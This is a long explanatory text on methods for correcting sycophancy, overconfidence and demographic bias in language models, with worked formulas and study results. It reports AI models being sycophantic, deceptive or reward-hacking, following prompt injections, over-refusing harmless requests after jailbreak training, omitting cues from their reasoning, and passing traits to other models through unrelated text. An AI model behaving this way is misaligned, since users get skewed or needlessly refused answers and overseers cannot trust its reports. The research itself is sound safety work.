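In August 2026, Anthropic published a much larger test of correcting faults that people had specified in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to correct ten faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy, deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) and concealing uncertainty. The last of these is close to the tomato assistant's problem.

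The researchers picked faults that were widely studied and that a deployed model might plausibly have. For each one, they gathered three to five public benchmarks for the agents to work on and a further one that the agents never saw. They also matched each fault to a model that scored between 5% and 90% on every benchmark, so that there was something to correct and the model probably had the ability to do better. They measured success as the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

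share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They knew the names of the benchmarks and the model's scores, but not the test questions.

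The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 39% for concealing uncertainty, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). On the hidden benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the uncorrected model for all ten faults.

These results are relevant to self-written data because the rules prohibited training data from the agents or any larger model. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 74% used the target model's own outputs. In one typical proposal against sycophancy, the model answers a question and the user objects with something like "Are you sure?". The model then writes two replies under different system prompts, one that keeps its answer and one that gives in, and DPO trains it to prefer keeping the answer. A model can write this kind of pair fairly reliably because the text clearly shows whether a reply keeps or abandons the answer.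 The text of the assistant's tomato pair did not clearly show that certainty had stayed the same between the two halves.

But the abridged proposal mentions no check that the model's original answer was right. If the gardener objects that the soil has been soaking wet for a week, a model trained this way might keep insisting on nitrogen. Correcting sycophancy could make overconfidence worse. Chen and colleagues guarded against this sort of danger in a later experiment, where they had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten faults together in an early version of Opus 4.8 and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and with about 2,400 examples it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training.

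Better data did not always help this much. Agents trying to reduce sycophancy in a small Qwen model closed at most 4.5% of the gap when they could write any data but had to use plain fine-tuning. Letting them add a term that kept the model close to a reference version of itself raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions on the method raised it to 26.4%. This experiment covered one fault in one model, and its scores came from different tests than the Opus experiment's. Still, a pair that isolates the right property may achieve little if the training method uses it poorly.

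The study also compared the agents with people. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the faults. Each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the people worked on, for example by 26% to 12% on sycophancy and 67% to 10% on jailbreaks.

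The comparison between people and agents was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted a plan and never saw a result, while the agents could revise their methods, and the researchers reported the best of roughly 150. The highest of 150 noisy scores is partly due to luck. Anthropic's summary contrasts 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for people, but the 85% averages the agents' best results from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. People had also chosen the faults and built the benchmarks before the agents started, which Chen and colleagues consider a sensible division of labour.

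A single benchmark was a poor target for correcting a named fault. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Agents that worked on one benchmark for this fault closed 70.9% of its gap, but the change on two other benchmarks was 2.0% and −11.9%. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that didn't. One model rejected for this overcorrection answered only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers caught the problem because they measured harmless requests separately.

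Pairs can also guard against overcorrection. The agents' best method for deception trained the model on both false statements, such as the wrong capital for a country, and true statements in the same setting. The model had to correct the false ones and accept the true ones, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. Bharadwaj and colleagues could similarly have included pairs in which the list was the better answer. The tomato company could add questions that deserve a confident reply, such as whether tomato plants need light.

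### What a name leaves to the generator

Naming the biases solves the coverage problem for those on the list. The researchers didn't have to rely on GPT-4o to think of jargon, and they could count the pairs they had for it. The other two writing failures remain. None of the five instructions for adding a bias specified how much to add, so GPT-4o decided the placement. The headings in the vague answer also show how an instruction about one feature can introduce another.

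Pairs written against a named bias don't address biases that nobody has named. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark, because they are new or were too mild in earlier models for anyone to build one, and that agents then have nothing to work towards. Even a well-known fault can be left off a list. Anthropic notes that the August study didn't measure political bias, although Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already reported in *A3* that an automated agent could reduce it.

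How the bias is described also matters. If the tomato company asks for pairs in which one answer gives a single cause and the other gives every common cause, the generator has to vary the diagnosis, which it might not do if asked only for pairs about overconfidence. But the company can make that more specific request only if someone there has noticed the missing causes.

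## Pairs made by removing the biasing information from the prompt

Some biases appear only when the prompt contains a particular detail. Suppose a gardener writes that her tomatoes probably need nitrogen and asks why their lower leaves are yellow. The assistant agrees with her, though it would have listed several causes if she had only asked the question. A developer can get a contrast pair by running the model on the question with and without her opinion and comparing the answers, so there is no need to ask the model to write one.

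A cue is a detail in the prompt that should not affect the answer but does, such as a user's opinion or a job candidate's gender. The model answers once with the cue and once without it. Because the contrast comes from changing the input, the model doesn't have to detect its own bias or predict its own answers. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested were bad at such predictions.

The comparison can detect only one kind of bias, as a rough sum shows:

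answer with the cue = right answer + bias that is always present + bias set off by the cue

answer without the cue = right answer + bias that is always present

Subtracting one answer from the other leaves only the bias the cue causes. If the assistant is overconfident about nitrogen whether or not the gardener mentions it, both answers will be overconfident and the comparison won't reveal it.

### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

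*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested a simpler approach, which is to leave the cue in and tell the model to disregard it. The test used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. Each decision came in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, making 520 prompts. A further "blinded" version of each decision mentioned neither race nor gender and used "they". The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

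Before a language model writes a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every word it could write next. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds:

response = logit("yes") − logit("no") = log(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

A response of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely. Each additional point multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7.

Stating race and gender moved GPT-4.1's response an average of 3.85 logits from its blinded response, in either direction, and Qwen's an average of 1.34. A rise of 3.85 logits multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 47, which would raise a 50% chance to 98%. These averages don't show how many decisions changed, because a model already almost certain to say "yes" would give the same answer after the same rise.

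The researchers then tried several ways of getting the models to disregard race and gender.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1: average distance from blinded response | Qwen: average distance from blinded response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a version without them, shown later in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

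Every instruction moved the models further from the answers they gave when they actually didn't know the person's race and gender, and asking them to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. In the scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits. When it estimated what it would have decided without knowing, it disfavoured them by 1.95.

These distances reflect more than discrimination. Asking Qwen to imagine not knowing also made it more inclined to say "yes" overall, which adds to the distance without favouring any group. The first three instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. With the last instruction, Christian and Mazor could no longer detect a preference for any group. A developer who checked only those averages might conclude that the instruction had worked, even though individual decisions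 had moved further from the blinded ones.

### Asking a copy that never saw the cue

A model can't forget part of a conversation, but a developer can start another copy of it that never saw that part. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and reading its answer. If the prompt doesn't contain the cue, the cue cannot affect the copy's answer, but the researchers still had to test whether the models would remove the cue properly and then accept the answer.

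The models were poor at removing the biasing information. GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. Its prompts to the copy never stated race or gender, but they contained gendered pronouns 33% of the time under the first instruction and 18% under the second. For Qwen, those figures were 78% and 65%. Some prompts also left out the question the copy was supposed to answer.

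The researchers therefore gave the models the answer to a correctly blinded prompt and checked whether they followed it. Both models overwhelmingly did so in the race and gender decisions. Their final responses were closer to the blinded responses than they were without any instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

The models overrode the blinded answer more often when the cue was which side of an argument the user was on. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, for example between roommates who disagree about when to wash up. Every prompt contained both people's accounts in full, and only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Swapping the labels shifted Qwen's support for a given position by an average of 16.10 logits, and GPT-4.1's by 9.34. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and leaned against the user by 5.94 logits. Qwen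 still favoured the user by more than 11 logits under every instruction.

The blinded version gave the two people labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded verdict 79% of the time and otherwise overrode it. It was more likely to accept a verdict for the user (83%) than one against (76%). Qwen accepted 94% of verdicts for the user and 89% of those against. Its reported overall rate of 85% is lower than both, so the three figures can't all be correct. Some sycophancy remained in both models, though far less than with instructions alone.

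Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they could see an unbiased answer and still sided with the user. That conclusion may be too strong for a gap of five to seven percentage points. The models could also see which side was the user's, and that label may have kept some of its usual influence. Still, overriding the unbiased answer leaves a record that a person can check, which an ordinary sycophantic answer does not.

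### Editing the prompt without adding a new difference

The two prompts must be identical apart from the cue, and a model may not be the best choice for editing them. Christian and Mazor took their decision scenarios from a dataset released by Tamkin and colleagues in 2023, in which a language model had written every version of every prompt. The prompts in each group were supposed to differ only in race, but in 91% of the groups they differed in other ways too. One scenario, about a 60-year-old woman applying to join the military, described her as "elderly" when she was white and "young" when she was Hispanic.

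If a second model then treats the two women differently, the cause could be its own bias or the first model's choice of adjective. Christian and Mazor avoided this ambiguity by writing one template per decision and having a program fill in the race, gender and pronouns. The 65 templates are also few enough for a person to read in an afternoon, unlike the 9,450 prompts in the original dataset.

### Training on the clean answer

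Asking a fresh copy corrects one answer at a time and adds to the cost of each. The alternative is to train the model to answer the cued prompt as it answers the clean one, meaning the same prompt without the cue. This is called consistency training. An early version for language models came from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Their procedure has three steps:

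1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without a cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue that favours a randomly chosen option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the cued prompt.

Because the option is random, the cue is sometimes right, so the model should learn to disregard it rather than contradict it. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

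Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 of these examples, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. They measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. On types of question not in the training data, this difference fell from 23% to 3% for the trained cue. Training the model on its own answers to prompts without the cue lowered it only to 16%, so most of the improvement came from adding the cue to the training prompts.

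In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to newer Google models and compared it with two variants. One trains the model's internal activations on the cued prompt to match those on the clean prompt. The other uses DPO, with the model's answer to the clean prompt as the chosen response and its answer to the cued prompt as the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

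| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Matched activations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. One possible reason is that Gemini already resisted most of the cues, so many of its pairs may have contained two nearly identical answers. Razin and colleagues found that such pairs can push a model in an unintended direction.

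The experiment also supports using a model's own answers as training data. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. It scored 89.1% when fine-tuned on its own clean answers.

The researchers treated jailbreaks the same way, with the text wrapped around a harmful request as the cue. Fine-tuning on clean answers reduced the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On one set of requests that only looked harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

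### Cues that were not in the training data

A developer can't list every cue in advance, so it matters whether training on one cue protects against others. Chua and colleagues found that it did to some extent. They trained on only one cue, the user's suggested answer, and the average effect of eight other biases fell from 43% to 27%. Training without cues lowered it to 38%.

| Bias not used in training | Effect before | Effect after |
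|---|---|---|
| An earlier example in the prompt has a wrong answer | 36% | 10% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 17% |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 59% |
| The order of two options changes | 51% | 49% |

The model also remained just as inconsistent across different wordings of the same question. It had learned to resist several kinds of misleading hint, but not to ignore irrelevant changes in general.

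Later results are less encouraging. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models to resist an argument for a wrong answer and tested them on five other cues. Llama 3.1 8B improved on average, but OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B did not, mainly because it became more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation.

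Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared four forms of consistency training on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026). All four made both models follow the trained cue less, but had a weaker effect on new kinds of cue. Fine-tuning on clean answers barely changed how often Llama followed the new cues. The models here answered with only a letter, while Imran and colleagues' Llama reasoned step by step, which may be why the two results for Llama differ.

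Training against a cue could lose much of its effect when the cue appeared elsewhere in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. When the same kind of cue came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its effect, and Llama fine-tuned on clean answers followed it more than before training. Spreading the training cues over four positions helped when the cue came at the end but halved the benefit for Llama when it came first.

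The training also made the models less responsive to correct cues. On questions that a model got wrong without help, a hint naming the correct answer lost about as much influence as a hint naming a wrong one. This happens because the training target is the same whatever the cue is. Discounting the cue may be acceptable when it is an opinion with no reasons attached, but a gardener who has seen the plant may well know something the assistant doesn't.

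### When there is no clean prompt

The method requires knowing the cue and being able to remove it. Some cues can't be removed, such as an answer's position in a list, which often affects which answer models prefer. A list has to have some order, so Chua and colleagues had no clean prompt to train on for this bias, and the bias hardly changed.

Imran and colleagues suggest a way around this called rate matching. The developer samples many answers to each version of a prompt, measures how often each version produces the behaviour in question, and uses reinforcement learning to bring the rates together. Every sampled answer earns a reward:

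reward = −(p − reference rate) × (T − p)

Here p is the rate for the version being trained, and T is 1 if this answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model picks the user's suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that picks it scores −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't scores −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. For a bias about order, the reference could be the average rate across orders, so no clean version is needed. The researchers tested rate matching only with clean prompts, so this use remains a proposal.

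Rate matching also addresses a side effect of training on whole answers. An answer to a clean prompt never mentions the cue, so a model that learns to copy it also learns not to mention the cue. After Imran and colleagues fine-tuned two models on clean answers, both mentioned the cue much less often even when it had still changed their answer, which makes the remaining bias harder for a reader to spot. Rate matching largely avoided this because its reward depends only on which option the model picks.

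### When other details give the cue away

Removing a cue from one place doesn't help if the model can infer the same information from somewhere else. The pronouns that GPT-4.1 and Qwen left in their prompts are a simple case. A harder one would be an application that omits the candidate's name and pronouns but mentions that she captained a women's football team. It would look blinded to a quick reader, but the model could still infer her gender.

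Both prompts would then contain the cue, so the developer would see little difference between the answers and might conclude that the model was fair. Training on the supposedly clean answer would teach the model to keep any bias that the mention of the football team had caused. Deleting the team as well would solve that problem, but it would also remove evidence that the candidate can lead people.

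### When the clean answer is biased too

If a model has a bias regardless of the prompt, its clean answer has that bias too, and consistency training uses that answer as the target. If an assistant's clean answer is that the plants definitely lack nitrogen, it learns to give the same answer to a gardener who says she suspects, perhaps rightly, that she has watered too much.

A version of this can be measured in Gupta and colleagues' training data, where the cue happened to name the correct option in 239 of the questions. Gemma's clean answer differed from the cue in 144 of them, and Llama's in 114. In those cases, the model was learning to keep a wrong answer when the prompt contained the right one.

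Gupta and colleagues used the known correct answers to keep good targets, correct some bad ones and drop the rest. The models then lost less of their response to correct hints but also resisted wrong hints less, so better targets alone didn't teach them when to trust a hint.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that already behaved badly. They fine-tuned open models to have a particular fault, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two used clean and cued prompts, and the others trained a model on its own selected, revised or graded answers. Depending on the method, training reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, and more often made it worse. It usually made reward hacking less common.

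Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens faults that are stable across different versions of a prompt and weakens those that are not. This fits habitual overconfidence well, but it fits their own sycophancy result less neatly, because those models had learned to agree with an answer the user proposed, and the clean prompts contained no such answer. If training simply removed whatever the cue triggers, the models should have improved.

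Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt, and that it could make a model consistently unsafe if that assumption fails. They therefore filtered their data, and for jailbreaks they kept only the requests that the model refused without the jailbreak wrapping. Overconfident diagnoses would be harder to filter out because they are harder to recognise than refusals.

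## Pairs written by other models or by several models

If all of the assistant's own answers are too certain, the company could ask a different model to write the tomato pairs, or split the work among several. This keeps the assistant's bias out of the pairs only where the other models don't share it. Those models also have their own habits, which the assistant may learn instead of what the company intended.

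### What a fixed pair of generators gives away

One simple method is to have a stronger model write every chosen answer and a weaker one write every rejected answer. This relies on the quality gap that Geng and colleagues studied. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci and colleagues examined a drawback of this method. If one model writes all the chosen answers, anything distinctive about its style also marks an answer as chosen, so training may teach the style instead of the quality.

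Their measure, Acc_f, shows how well a single feature f predicts which answer is the chosen one. The feature is something an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Suppose we always guess that the answer with a list is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both answers have a list or neither does. Acc_f is the share of guesses that are right:

Acc_f = P(only the chosen answer has f) + ½ × P(both have f or neither does)

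Let p_c be the share of the stronger model's answers that have the feature, and p_r the share of the weaker model's. If the two models write independently, then:

P(only the chosen answer has f) = p_c × (1 − p_r)

P(both or neither) = p_c × p_r + (1 − p_c) × (1 − p_r)

Putting these into the definition, most of the terms cancel, leaving ½ + ½(p_c − p_r). If the weaker model uses the feature more, we would guess the other way round, so the general result is:

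Acc_f = ½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

For example, suppose the stronger model uses lists in 70% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%. In 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, only the chosen answer has a list. In another 42%, both answers or neither have one, and a coin flip picks the chosen answer in half of those. The guess is therefore right in 49% + 21% = 70% of pairs, as the formula gives. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this percentage.

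An average over all prompts can hide a stronger giveaway within individual subjects. If the stronger model uses lists more often in answers about mathematics and less often in answers about code, the two differences may cancel in the average. A model in training can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject, because it can distinguish mathematics from code.

Curci and colleagues want Acc_f to be 0.5 for every feature that should not matter. This is sensible for lists, but a bias that both generators share also scores 0.5. If 90% of each generator's tomato answers give nitrogen as the only cause, that feature doesn't predict which answer is chosen, and training doesn't remove the bias. To correct it, the company needs pairs in which this feature predicts the label well, with the single-cause answers rejected.

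### What a larger pool removes

When many models write the pairs, a different two may supply each pair, and the model that likes lists is sometimes the chosen one and sometimes the rejected one. What then matters is the average gap:

Acc_f = ½ + ½ × |average of (p_c − p_r)|

Suppose the same two models, with lists in 70% and 30% of their answers, each write the chosen answer in half the pairs. The gap is then +0.4 in half the pairs and −0.4 in the rest, so it averages zero and Acc_f falls to 0.5. If the model that uses more lists also writes better, and so provides 75% of the chosen answers, the average gap is 0.2 and Acc_f is 0.6.

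Pooling therefore removes a giveaway completely only if the feature is unrelated to what determines which answer is chosen. If better models also tend to sound more certain, the chosen answers will sound more certain too, however many models the company adds. The same happens if the judge ranks answers higher for sounding certain.

Curci and colleagues started with the preference data originally used to train OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Many models had written the answers in that data, and a judge model had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but had a single pair of models write new answers, with the larger model's answer always marked as preferred. They repeated this with five different pairs. Training on the original data raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, from 38.75%. Training on data from a single pair changed it by −0.14 points on average,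 with results from −0.88 to +0.67.

That comparison changes both the generators and the judge. A judge can pick the better answer to each prompt, while the size rule is wrong whenever the smaller model does better. Some of the 4.94-point difference may therefore come from how the better answer was chosen rather than from style.

Separate evidence suggests that style played a part. Models trained on answers from a single pair of models learned to tell chosen from rejected answers about 27% more accurately than those trained on the original data, yet did worse on benchmarks. Length was an obvious clue in three of the five pairs, where the chosen answer was longer more than 80% of the time, but not in the two pairs from the OLMo 2 family. The researchers therefore recorded 11 formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and the way the answer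 marks its final result, and trained a simple classifier on those features alone. It ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers did not remove the formatting differences and train again, so the link to the poor benchmark results is plausible but unproven.

They then tried a pool without a judge. Nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, wrote the answers, and the answer from the higher tier always counted as chosen. The table gives the average change in points over seven benchmarks.

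| Trained model | Single pairs (average) | Nine generators, no judge | Original data, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The pool helped three of the four models, though less than the original data did. The gains were also uneven. Qwen1.5 4B improved by 9.11 points on an instruction-following test but lost 3.11 points on school mathematics.

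The design of the pool may explain why it did not help more. Top-tier models wrote only chosen answers and bottom-tier models wrote only rejected ones, so only the middle tier appeared in both roles. If 80% of top-tier answers and 20% of bottom-tier answers have some feature, a single pair from those tiers gives an Acc_f of 0.8, and the whole pool still gives 0.7. A model in training could therefore still use the feature to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, though less reliably.

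All of these results concern general ability. Curci and colleagues did not start with a bias and check whether a pool corrected it.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Pooling pairs from several models can dilute habits that the models don't share. Pooling helps less the more often models from different companies go wrong in the same way.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

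Using models from different companies did little to prevent them from making the same errors. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points, while higher accuracy raised it much more. According to the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

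These percentages probably overstate how much bias the models share. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than if they picked at random. And if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct option and appear to share an error. This would affect the best models most.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. The measure counts only the agreement beyond chance:

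similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For questions with k options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂:

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

For two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers questions where both happen to pick the same wrong option. If the models agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options instead of its single pick, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

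They used this to test whether a separate judge is impartial. Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in the same family as correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller model scored 41%.

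Even if the tomato company uses another company's model as its judge, that judge may still approve an unsupported diagnosis if it would have made the same one. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable, which fits the effect of accuracy that Kim and colleagues found. Switching to the strongest model available may therefore give a company a judge with more knowledge but somewhat less independence from the model it checks.

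A third measurement comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average correlation was 0.78 after excluding the 154 questions whose outcomes seemed likely to have been in the models' training data.

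The calculation itself raises this correlation, because the same outcome goes into both errors, so it is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it looks. If two forecasters guess independently and at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions where "yes" and "no" are equally common, their errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research and may not be comparable.

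All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. They may have learned it from the same human writing. Across five topics, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with the errors human forecasters made before ChatGPT appeared, though five topics are too few to be sure.

### What each extra model adds

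Suppose n models estimate the same quantity, each model's error has variance v, and any two models' errors have correlation c. The variance of the sum of their errors is n × v, plus c × v for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of models. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = v × (c + (1 − c)/n)

If c is 0, the variance falls to v/n, so five models give a fifth of the variance of one. If c is 1, extra models add nothing. For values in between, adding models shrinks only the (1 − c)/n part, so the variance never falls below c × v. The effective number of independent models is 1/(c + (1 − c)/n), the formula Ma and colleagues used for similar software tests.

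| Number of models | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

At the correlation in the forecasting study, five models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models never raises that above 1.3. (Spiro gives 1.3 for three models, but the formula gives about 1.2.) These figures only illustrate what could happen with contrast pairs, since nobody has shown that models' errors are equally correlated in forecasting an election and writing about tomato leaves.

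The formula covers only how errors vary around their average, not the average error itself, which does not shrink if every model shares it.

For writing pairs, though, an average can be too pessimistic, because the company needs only one of its generators to write an answer that mentions overwatering. If each of five models independently mentioned it 20% of the time, at least one would mention it for 67% of the questions. That figure would be lower if the models tended to omit it on the same questions, but a pool could still supply examples that the assistant would never write. The judge then has to rate the better answer higher, and a judge biased towards nitrogen as the obvious cause may mark that answer down for hedging.

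### Panels of judges

The usual response to an unreliable judge is to take a majority vote among several models. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10%. If instead half of each judge's errors are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on about 13%, and 10 of those 13 percentage points come from the shared errors. Adding more judges would remove most of the other three points but none of the 10.

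A vote can also make faulty pairs look sound. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a case from his own research. DeepSeek was asked to write contrast pairs in Turkish, each with one answer faithful to a short text and one that contradicted it. Three judges (DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM) then had to pick the faithful answer. But the program mistakenly limited DeepSeek's output to five tokens, or pieces of words, and none of the supposedly false answers was a proper one. Of these, 81.0% were the start of a polite opening such as "Of course", 12.2% repeated the faithful answer word for word, and 6.8% were other fragments.

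The majority vote still picked the faithful answer 96.2% of the time. Preferring a complete answer to a broken one is easy, so this score didn't measure whether the judges could recognise a false statement. GLM's much lower score on its own was a clue that something was wrong, but the vote hid it. Ballı raises this only as a possibility, and notes that the result also fits the standard case for panels, in which the majority makes up for a weak member. He cites one earlier study in which a varied panel of small judges outperformed a large judge, and another in which several judges together amplified a bias.

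The usual checks made the error harder to recognize. GLM's low score on the Turkish pairs persisted when the sample grew from 50 pairs to 500. The score rose to 100% when Gemini wrote the false answers, because a separate part of the program handled Gemini's answers and had no such limit. That rise seemed to confirm a real interaction between generator and judge. Ballı found the fault only by reading 20 of the answers. With the limit raised, 98.8% of DeepSeek's false answers were valid, and GLM picked the faithful answer 99% of the time.

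He recommends reading 15 to 20 pairs from every generator before calculating anything. The number comes from a short formula. To have a probability C of seeing at least one faulty pair when a share p of them are faulty, a person has to read:

number of pairs ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty pair, someone must read 13 pairs if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. The formula holds only if the reader recognises every fault on sight. A reader will notice an answer that stops after "Of course", but may not notice that an answer about yellow leaves omits a cause.

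Software can find some faults without anyone reading the pairs. Ballı also made 50 pairs with a program that changed one number in a sentence, and deliberately had it skip the change in 20 of them. Comparing the two halves of each pair character by character found all 20. A developer whose generators produce free-form text can still use this check to find identical halves, but it won't detect when two differently worded answers make the same mistake.

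### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The faults described so far are visible to a reader with the right knowledge. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through text that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. The model that generates the text is called the teacher, and the model trained on it is called the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a number and fine-tune the student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than before.

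The effect reportedly depends on the teacher and student having been adapted from the same base model. If so, replacing the assistant with another model built on that base would offer little protection, while using one built on a different base would be much safer. Later studies disagree about the effect's cause and limits.

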